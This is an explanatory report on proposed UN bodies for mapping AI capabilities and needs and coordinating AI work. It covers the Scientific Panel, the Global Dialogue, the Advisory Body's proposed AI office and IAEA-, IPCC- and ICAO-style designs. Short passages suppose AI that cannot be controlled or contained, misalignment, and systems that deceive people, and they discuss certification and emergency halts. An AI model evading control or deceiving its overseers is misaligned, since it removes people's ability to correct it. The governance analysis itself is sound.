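# A United Nations Body to Map AI and Coordinate Its Use: Proposed Designs, Links to the Security Council and Overlap with Existing Agencies

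## What a UN body for coordinating AI would be, and how the UN decides

A United Nations body for coordinating artificial intelligence (AI) would map what AI systems can do and what countries need, use the map to plan shared work, and coordinate the agencies that carry out that work. No such body exists, but some parts of it do. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on how to govern AI. Other parts, such as a central AI office or a formal route for bringing AI dangers before the UN Security Council, remain proposals.

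### The problem

Governments have to make decisions about AI with little evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts created by the Assembly (the Scientific Panel), calls this an "evidence dilemma" because officials need evidence before they make large decisions, but by the time it arrives, it may be too late to act. Many governments also lack the means to use or regulate AI. The Scientific Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, do not have the expertise to assess frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They also lack computing power. By estimates the Panel cites, the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China holds 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%.

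Dozens of organisations work on AI without a common plan. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that advised the Secretary-General in 2023 and 2024, wrote in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that this work had grown up field by field, "without an overarching strategy". Of 57 UN entities surveyed in February 2024, 44 replied, and together they reported 50 documents on AI governance. Part of the reason is that no agency has a mandate for AI as a whole, and each deals mainly with one kind of ministry. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, works with ministries in those fields, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with telecommunications ministries, and the International Labour Organization with labour ministries.

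Participation in AI initiatives outside the UN is narrow. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent ones, among them the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety. It found that 118 countries had joined none of them, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group. Seven countries had joined all seven, but this figure is of little use because the sample included a G7 statement, which no country outside the G7 could have joined. The count also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, all of which had very wide support. The figure of 118 therefore measures absence from the smaller groups where much of the early negotiating took place. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a paradox that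 frameworks multiply while few states take a steady part in them.

### Three tasks and three kinds of map

Mapping means collecting and comparing evidence about AI in order to guide decisions. The word covers three different products.

A capability map is an assessment of what AI systems can do and what risks follow. The Scientific Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 is an example. It synthesises existing research in seven domains, from the science of AI to economics, security and child safety.

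A needs map assesses what a country has and lacks in computing power, data, skills, law and institutions. The Advisory Body recommended using UNESCO's diagnostic tool, the AI Readiness Assessment Methodology, to find each country's gaps. According to the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, UNESCO also runs six-month courses in which officials from Africa and small island states apply the tool to problems in their own countries.

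An activity inventory lists what organisations are already doing on AI. The UN has one, the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable database that went online on 15 December 2025 with over 750 initiatives from more than 50 UN entities, according to ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub*. The total includes both UN bodies' own uses of AI, such as a speech-to-text service at the World Intellectual Property Organization and a satellite project to monitor mines in South Africa and Lesotho, and their work helping governments regulate it. An earlier directory, which ITU compiles every year from other agencies' submissions, grew from 406 projects in 2024 to 729 in 2025, though some of that growth may reflect fuller reporting.

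Planning means using the maps to agree on a prioritised list of shared work. Implementation coordination means assigning the agreed tasks to organisations, financing them, and checking that they are done.

In a hypothetical case, a capability map shows that chatbots give unreliable medical answers in many African languages. A needs map shows that six countries have no data to test for this, and an activity inventory shows that four agencies train health officials there but none collects test data. Planning would mean agreeing to make collecting that data the priority. Implementation coordination would mean assigning the work to one organisation, finding the money, and checking a year later that the data exist.

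### Who decides what at the UN

Whether anyone could give out such a job depends on how the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, distributes power.

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Important questions, including the budget, need two thirds of the members present and voting. Other questions need a simple majority, and many resolutions pass by consensus, without a vote. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but it can only make recommendations to states, which are free to ignore them. It has firmer powers within the UN, where it approves the budget and can create subsidiary organs (bodies that help with its work) by its own decision, without a new treaty.

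The Security Council is much smaller than the General Assembly and, within its field, much stronger. Of its 15 members, five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, so it can bind states that had no say in them. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Much of what the Council produces, including debates and statements, is not binding.

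The Secretariat is the UN's staff, under the Secretary-General. It prepares meetings and writes reports for the Assembly and the Council, and carries out what they ask of it. It includes the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The Secretary-General can convene experts without a resolution, but the Assembly must approve new posts in the regular budget.

Specialised agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO are more independent. Each has its own treaty, member states and budget, and an agreement links it to the UN. The Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 states, negotiates those agreements. It may then consult the agencies and make recommendations to them, but it cannot give them orders. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which also works on AI, is not a specialised agency; the Assembly created it and can direct it.

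The verbs in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two new AI bodies, show these lines of authority. The Assembly "establishes" the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and "requests" the Secretary-General to support them. But it only "encourages" the specialised agencies to consider the results, "within their respective mandates and resources".

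The General Assembly could create a coordinating body by majority vote, but that body could not compel governments to hand over information, let alone companies, which answer to national law. The Security Council could compel governments, but only on matters it considers part of peace and security, and only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. Two of those members are the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the Scientific Panel. Companies and civil society groups attend most AI meetings, but Natorski concludes that states still decide the agenda, the text and what happens afterwards.

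### From advisory report to yearly meeting

The existing pieces came about in under three years.

- 26 October 2023: Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body for 12 months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.
- September 2024: The Advisory Body published its final report, which recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, among other things. On 22 September member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and in it committed themselves to both.
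- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote.
- 12 February 2026: The Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, a date listed in UNRIC's *Library Backgrounder Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the UN's regional information centre.
- 1 July 2026: The Panel released its preliminary report. The United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027.
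- 6 and 7 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva.
- 3 and 4 May 2027: The second Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York.

The Compact promised the Dialogue 22 months before its first meeting. The Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled at least three times in those 22 months.

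### What the Global Dialogue is for

In resolution 79/325 the UN General Assembly defined the Dialogue as a platform to discuss international cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned. The discussions should help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and help close digital divides between and within countries. The Assembly listed seven subjects:

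- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

Military AI is outside the remit of both the Dialogue and the Panel.

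The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York and always alongside another UN event. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year. Each session includes a plenary for governments and other participants, with a high-level segment for governments; a presentation of the Panel's annual report; and thematic discussions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not provide for governments to adopt that summary. It also provides no new money. The Secretary-General has to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and donors may add voluntary contributions, which must be public.

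The United Nations (2026) reported six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions for the first session. The Secretary-General's office, the ITU, ODET and UNESCO jointly ran the secretariat. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw emerging convergence. First, AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. Second, persistent divides in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment. Third, human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few delegations would probably disagree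 with any of these points, and none of them specifies an organisation to do a task, a sum of money or a deadline.

The Co-Chairs of the second session, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. During that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

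### Which tasks existing bodies perform

Mapping is the task that existing bodies come closest to performing. The Scientific Panel maps AI capabilities every year, though the Assembly barred it from covering military AI or prescribing policy. For mapping needs, UNESCO has its tool, the International Monetary Fund has an AI Preparedness Index, and the ITU is developing a readiness framework, but none of these bodies has the job of merging the results into one comparable picture. The Resource Hub is a working inventory of the UN system's activities, but UN tools are still hard to find and duplication persists, according to a presentation of the hub in Geneva that Richardson recounts in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

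Planning has barely begun. The 2027 consultations come closest, but a set of agreed priority areas would still not be a work plan. ODET also has a smaller project under way, a laboratory in Valencia. According to UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026), the laboratory studies how different countries govern AI and helps them put governance into practice. Its work could inform a plan, but it does not give ODET authority to write one for other agencies.

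UN agencies run hundreds of AI programmes under their own mandates and from their own budgets, but no UN body has the job of dividing agreed AI work among them, paying for it and checking the results. The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI dates from October 2020 and has over 50 UN entities as members. According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, its functions are to exchange information, strengthen capacity inside the UN system and help agencies cooperate when they support member states. These functions do not include assigning tasks or allocating money. In 2024 the Advisory Body found no dedicated global fund for building AI capacity. Guterres called for a $3 billion fund in February 2026, but that July the commentary in Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) still treated the fund's financing and operation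 as open questions.

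## The bodies that have been proposed and what each would do

Officials, advisers and researchers have proposed international bodies for AI since at least 2019. The proposals differ mainly in how much power the body would have. The weakest is a small office that would help existing UN agencies work together. The strongest could set standards, oversee how governments apply them, and coordinate a halt to the use of a dangerous model.

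In an early proposal from 2019, Luke Kemp and co-authors suggested a UN coordinator of AI law that would align existing legal efforts and encourage treaties on neglected subjects. In 2023, the Secretary-General asked for a larger body.

### Guterres's call for a new UN entity

In July 2023 the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three organisations that could inspire it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not secretly making weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common safety rules for air travel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments.

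The entity would help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks. It would also "establish and administer" whatever monitoring and governance mechanisms governments agreed on. Guterres wanted it to gather experts whom any country could consult, because governments lacked people who understood the technology. He also wanted it to support joint research on AI tools for development.

Guterres did not say who would belong to the entity, who would pay for it, or whether it would inspect, as the IAEA does, or only report, as the IPCC does. He gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern: the public could already use powerful models, AI tools could move around the world leaving almost no trace, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. All three count against the nuclear model, which he had listed first.

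### Four institutions for advanced AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates the jobs that Guterres had combined. It lists eight functions, four of which concern research and access: doing safety research, building agreement on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. The paper then groups the functions into four possible institutions.

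- A Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the IPCC, would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It would have little research on the most advanced systems to work from, and governments might politicise it.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The precedents are ICAO and the IAEA. Its standards would have to keep up with the technology, and countries would need a reason to join.
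- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would bring advanced AI to societies that lack it, much as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, does with vaccines. But people could misuse the same systems, and access is worth little to a country without the infrastructure and training to use them.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models, on the pattern of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Companies might refuse the access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that build the models.

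Ho and colleagues present these as idealised models. They leave open whether new or existing organisations should take on the roles, and they do not place them all under the UN. They judge that the strongest powers, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, would help to manage rivalry between states but would only "maybe" help to make AI development safe. Five of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or had a contract with OpenAI. The Governance Organization might one day monitor both companies.

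In 2023 existing institutions covered little of this list. The OECD, the G7 and the ITU had started to build agreement on risks and opportunities, and two international standards organisations had begun work on AI standards. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled exports of some AI chips or chip-making equipment to China. The paper found that countries had little help applying standards, and that there was little oversight or certification.

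### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members Guterres chose, settled on a lighter arrangement in September 2024. It made seven recommendations:

1. a scientific panel that would publish a yearly report, quarterly digests, and extra reports when new risks appeared
2. a policy dialogue twice a year
3. an exchange where standards organisations would compare AI standards and look for gaps
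4. a network of centres to train officials and researchers
5. a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and tools
6. a global framework for the data used to train AI
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are altered versions of the first two proposals. The Advisory Body wanted governments to use the dialogue to voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overstretched their agencies, but none of the seven subjects that the General Assembly later set for the Global Dialogue mentions incidents.

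The Advisory Body suggested that an agency such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law begin work on the data framework. The framework would set out common definitions, standards for recording where training data came from, and model agreements for sharing data across borders. It would not create new rights over data and would not have to be legally binding.

The seventh recommendation comes closest to a coordinating body. The AI office would report to the Secretary-General, deal with civilian AI only, and borrow some of its staff from agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO. It would support the other six initiatives, keep in touch with companies, civil society and academics, and advise the Secretary-General. The Advisory Body called it the "glue" between these efforts, which does not explain much, but its list of tasks for the first year is more specific. The office would:

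- publish an annual list of priority areas for investment, to guide both the fund and other donors
- review AI policies around the world and draw up a map of the organisations involved
- report to member states on its progress every quarter
- set up a steering committee with the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD) and others, which would review their joint work every three months.

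The investment list would be a form of planning, and the steering committee would be a first step towards coordinating implementation. But the committee would depend on voluntary cooperation, since a specialised agency that disagreed with its priorities could carry on as before.

Guterres had also asked the Advisory Body to consider a full international agency. The Body concluded that nobody had yet made a convincing case for an agency that could demand reports, check compliance and enforce rules, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. An office inside the Secretariat could use existing staff and budget procedures.

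The Advisory Body did say that governments could later consider an agency if developers seemed likely to build AI that no one could control or contain, if someone deployed systems that no one could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". Such an agency could set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations, and coordinate emergency responses.

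The Advisory Body recommended waiting, but it also warned that AI develops so fast and is so opaque that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. It proposed that experts keep watch and that the scientific panel commission research on the question. This works only if the experts can recognise an uncontrollable system early, which would be hard for a panel that mainly synthesises existing research.

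### Why the Global Digital Compact has no AI office

The Compact took up only part of this package. A few days before member states adopted it, Ermert's *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform* compared the latest draft with the seven recommendations. The draft included the panel, the dialogue and the idea of a fund, but not the standards exchange, the capacity network, the data framework or the AI office.

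The public record does not settle why the office was dropped. Ermert wrote that it "probably" went too far for some member states, but she quoted no government, so this is her inference. The Advisory Body's remark about expensive new organisations gives it some support, though that remark concerned a full agency, not a small office. Timing may also have mattered. The Advisory Body presented its final report on the Thursday before the summit, when negotiators were still finishing the text. The three ideas that survived were already in the draft, and there was little time to negotiate a new office.

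According to UNCTAD slides, governments asked the Secretary-General to propose an office within the UN and to take into account the recommendation for a fund. The UN now has ODET, which does some of what the Advisory Body wanted an AI office to do but cannot set priorities for other agencies.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, told reporters that the UN could reconsider creating an agency if growing risks made such a body's functions necessary.

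### An observatory and certification for artificial general intelligence

Eight months later another group of experts concluded that governments should start preparing for an agency. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly had asked them to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The Council consists of former Presidents of the Assembly, as dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) explains. It is not a governing body of the UN, and its reports do not commit member states. NDTV's headline, *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, nevertheless attributed the warning to the UN itself.

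Jerome Glenn, head of the research organisation The Millennium Project, chaired the group. Its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The group submitted its report to the President of the General Assembly and released it in May 2025.

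Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the former Presidents, summarises what the group wanted. The General Assembly would hold a special session on AGI to address four proposals:

- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give member states early warnings
- an international system to certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention, which would set shared objectives and leave room for more detailed protocols later
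- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible.

The observatory would partly overlap with the Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly established three months after the report came out. Bengio now co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to a United Nations briefing, and Glenn quotes him as regretting that it has no working group on AGI. One group looks at misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. But Bengio says that most members worry more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and that some resist discussing dangers they consider hypothetical.

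Certification would be harder to set up. A certificate would confirm that a system follows human values, remains under control and does not deceive people. Yet the same report warns that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. If developers cannot show that a system is safe, it is hard to see what test an international certifier would use. The certifier could refuse certificates until someone found a test, but if certificates were compulsory, that would amount to a ban on AGI, which is much more to ask of governments than a system of best practices.

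The agency is still a distant prospect. In May 2026, a year after the report, Glenn listed the special session as something for member states to request. He also suggested a draft resolution to set up a "Committee of the Willing" that would carry out the feasibility study.

### A platform with some power of oversight

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025) sets out the most ambitious of the recent UN-centred designs. It comes from the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The contributors included European academics and people from Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese state bodies.

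The programme proposes a global AI safety and governance platform with a mandate from the General Assembly. It would build on ODET and other UN bodies and combine their separate AI agendas. In these respects it resembles the Advisory Body's office, but it would also set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". Over time, international conventions would give member states obligations, and the platform could check compliance.

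An appendix lists mechanisms such a system could include. Countries would share reports of dangerous capabilities in frontier models across borders. Development banks and the UN would set up funds for poorer countries, which would also have lighter obligations. Governments, companies and the public could use a dispute procedure. For extreme risks, countries would agree in advance on how to suspend experiments, stop the deployment of a model or freeze money. The World Internet Conference programme also proposes that experts discuss routine risks and that ministers or heads of government discuss those that could affect whole societies.

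Much of this depends on steps that the programme leaves vague. A General Assembly mandate would give the platform legitimacy but could not oblige any state to accept oversight. Obligations would have to come from the conventions, which would bind only the countries that joined. The outline of the emergency mechanism leaves open who could order a halt, on what evidence, and what would happen if a company or its government refused. The outline of the platform does not specify how its members would vote or who would pay its running costs.

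### Which proposal covers which task

The table compares the five more detailed proposals. A dash means the proposal's outline names no body or mechanism for the task.

| Task | Guterres (2023) | Ho and colleagues (2023) | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (2024) | AGI group chaired by Glenn (2025) | World Internet Conference programme (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability map | Monitoring of risks, no detail | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific panel | Observatory | Early-warning system, with the Scientific Panel's support |
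| Needs map | – | General study of barriers to using AI | UNESCO's tool, with help from the capacity network | – | – |
| Planning | – | – | AI office's yearly investment list | – | Shared agenda for UN bodies |
| Funding | – | Access to AI through the Collaborative | Global fund | – | Funds through the UN and development banks |
| Standards | Global standards, no detail | Governance Organization | Standards exchange, which would set no rules itself | Best practices and certification | Platform sets standards |
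| Verification | Monitoring, if governments agree | Possibly the Governance Organization | Only in a possible later agency | Certification | Oversight, with obligations from conventions |
| Emergency response | Capacity to respond, no detail | – | Only in a possible later agency | Early warnings only | Joint procedures to halt experiments or models |
| Route to the Security Council | – | – | – | – | – |

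Glenn's group, which worried most about catastrophe, concentrated on warnings and certification and offered little on planning or money, while the Advisory Body did the reverse. The World Internet Conference programme covers almost every task, but often in a single line of its appendix.

The last row is empty even though Guterres made his call in the Security Council. The Advisory Body came closest to filling it. It suggested that a future agency could monitor AI systems that might threaten international peace and security, and report serious breaches, but it did not specify who would receive the reports.

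### What the nuclear, climate and aviation bodies depend on

Most of these designs borrow from the IAEA, the IPCC or ICAO. Each of those bodies works under particular conditions, some of which fit AI better than others.

#### Nuclear inspection

The IAEA's inspectors can count what they monitor, since a nuclear weapon requires special material and large facilities, and states control much of both. By contrast, the Advisory Body pointed out that the term AI covers a vast range of uses, that companies hold many of the strongest capabilities, and that turning AI into a weapon may be neither expensive nor hard to hide.

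The agency also relies on an exchange in which states accept inspections and get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. The Advisory Body counted 182 states with comprehensive inspection agreements. An AI body could similarly offer computing power or access to models, but private companies own most of these resources.

Inspections can miss a great deal, even when the material can be counted. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five international security arrangements, recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and the IAEA's inspectors confirmed the violations afterwards. Arrangements without inspections have done worse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors revealed it. Wasil and colleagues conclude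 that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification. They also note that the United States rejected one way of verifying the biological convention because it might expose companies' confidential information. AI developers could raise the same objection.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions respond, and companies play a much larger part than they did in early nuclear work. Governments also lack a shared sense of alarm like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

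Advanced chips are the usual suggestion for what inspectors could count in AI, since they are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who argued that verification could become about as manageable for AI as for nuclear arms control if it focused on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance. Other researchers in the review are less sure. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than nuclear material. And once someone has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, others can copy them without repeating the training.

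Falling costs are a further problem. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Inspectors who began by watching a few very large data centres would soon have to watch many smaller ones. Chip controls could therefore delay the spread of the most advanced capabilities but could not keep a given capability scarce for long.

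#### Climate science

The IPCC depends on a large body of published research, which scientists assess and summarise, and on governments that want a common account of the facts, so it needs no inspectors. The Advisory Body credited it with making cooperation easier and steering the UN's climate negotiations towards concrete measures.

Researchers have published plenty of work on AI, and the Scientific Panel has shown that experts can assess it for governments. This is the borrowed model that the UN has come closest to building, probably because states do not have to open any laboratories or accept any rules.

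A panel of this kind can sum up what is public, but it may miss the newest systems, which matter most for an early warning. Unlike climate scientists, who can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, outside researchers can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Ho and colleagues warned of limited scientific research on advanced AI, and the Advisory Body described an imbalance of information between the companies that run expensive AI laboratories and everyone else.

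The Scientific Panel also differs from the IPCC in that its reports go to the Global Dialogue, which is not held under a treaty, whereas IPCC reports feed into negotiations under a climate treaty.

#### Aviation rules

ICAO's standards work because airlines and governments need them. A plane that takes off from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit, and a country that ignores the standards risks losing access to other countries' airspace and airports. The Advisory Body said that industry and government experts write the standards, which are enforced through restrictions on market access.

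Some of the same commercial interest exists in AI. Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, told the Advisory Body that inconsistent rules raise their costs. Ho and colleagues add that developers may be unwilling to export to countries with unsuitable regulation. A common standard could therefore save companies money and bring services to countries that might otherwise go without.

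But aviation has advantages that AI lacks. Aviation technology is well established, officials can usually tell a civilian plane from a military one, and nearly every country has an aviation regulator. General-purpose AI changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses, and few governments can assess the leading systems. By mid-2024 the main international standards organisations had adopted 117 standards related to AI, by the Advisory Body's count, but they had not agreed on definitions of basic terms such as "safety" and "fairness". Restricting market access is also less effective when users can download a model or reach it over the internet. It could work where a large market is willing to shut out a company, but relying on this gives the biggest economies more say than a UN body.

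### The case for combining several models

Researchers commonly propose combining functions from several existing organisations: scientific assessment from the IPCC, standards from ICAO, inspection from the IAEA and shared research from CERN. Hatz finds this approach in several of the works she reviewed, including those by Ho and colleagues and by Wasil and colleagues. Few researchers still argue for copying one organisation whole. The Advisory Body advised governments to decide which functions they need before asking which institution to imitate.

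Defenders of the IAEA model have a good reply to the usual complaint that AI is not like uranium, which is that they can adopt only the parts of the model that are workable. If software is impossible to inspect but chips are not, an agreement can provide for inspecting the chips alone. If governments will accept a scientific panel now and an inspectorate only after a crisis, they can start with the panel. Hatz goes further and argues that even failed comparisons are useful, because researchers learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. She also says the nuclear comparison has given researchers precise terms for rivalry between states and made bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of this shows that an IAEA for AI would work, and she does not claim that it does.

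The harder objection is that a function borrowed from an existing agency may not work without the conditions that support it there. ICAO's standards have force because countries can turn away planes that don't meet them. If an AI body used the same procedure to write standards but had nothing to withhold from those who ignored them, its standards would only be recommendations. The World Internet Conference programme is open to this objection because it takes features from the climate, aviation, nuclear and health systems but includes much less on what would make governments and companies comply.

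The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is a model that avoids part of the difficulty. It has no treaty and no physical material to track, as nuclear inspectors have with uranium. Members review each other's performance, and the Advisory Body found that countries and companies that fall short suffer damage to their reputations. Peer review of national AI rules would be cheaper than inspection and could start sooner. However, the Task Force began with seven rich countries, and a UN body would have to win the same acceptance from a much more divided membership. Reviewing a government's rules would also reveal little about what a company is building.

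A mixture of models could leave AI with a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Hatz reports that several scholars expect this outcome. Work could continue in one institution when another is stuck, but the institutions' efforts would overlap, which is the problem the Advisory Body's office was supposed to solve.

Nuclear history also shows that a well-designed body may never be set up. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the UN. The plan would have given an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy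 the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like and what they would gain from restraint.

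## Mapping what AI systems can do and what risks they carry

The UN has made more progress on mapping AI's capabilities than on any other part of these proposals. By the end of September 2026, the Scientific Panel had published two assessments, a general report in July and a brief on a single incident. Its members can read whatever researchers and companies publish, but they cannot force anyone to share unpublished information.

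### Choosing the 40 members

Secretary-General Guterres ran a call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly.

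The criteria in the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. Governments could nominate candidates, and Guterres had to give these nominations "due consideration". UN employees could not apply, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an institution. The work is unpaid, which probably favours people whose employers will give them the time. The final list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

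The Assembly usually approves such lists quietly, but this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, so the other 72 member states did not vote. The United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's "mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated.

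The rules on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly requires candidates to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and to keep the declaration up to date if appointed. The resolution does not specify who judges a conflict, when a member must step aside, or whether the public can see the declarations. These omissions matter because some members come from the private sector. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, as UN experts on mission.

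### Who writes the reports, and from what evidence

The members write the reports themselves. For the July report, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told reporters at a UN briefing that the writing took about a month and a half. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit, and answered to the Panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, including the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office.

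ODET coordinates the secretariat but does not direct the scientific work, and no UN body has to approve the findings. This makes the Panel freer than the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio mentioned the "political wrangling" over that summary when he explained why the UN had separated science from policy.

That freedom also makes the Panel's findings easier for governments to disown, because no government has approved them as governments approve IPCC summaries. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies of this kind lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

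The Assembly limited the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but it has no power to test a model or demand a document. It can use what companies publish, and its account of how developers decide that a model is too dangerous to release, for example, cites the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

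### What the Panel may not do

The Panel may not discuss military AI. This rules out autonomous weapons, and also chemical and biological risks to the extent that they concern the military. The boundary is awkward to apply. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software is useful to both criminals and armies, but the Panel may discuss only its use by criminals.

The Panel is also not allowed to prescribe policy. At the July briefing, a reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Ressa replied that staying out of policy makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Another reporter objected that the IPCC had spent years explaining climate science without getting governments to act. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to find agreement on policy, and that scientists remain free to campaign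 outside the Panel. His answer depends on the Dialogue reaching such agreement, and its first session ended with a summary that governments did not have to adopt.

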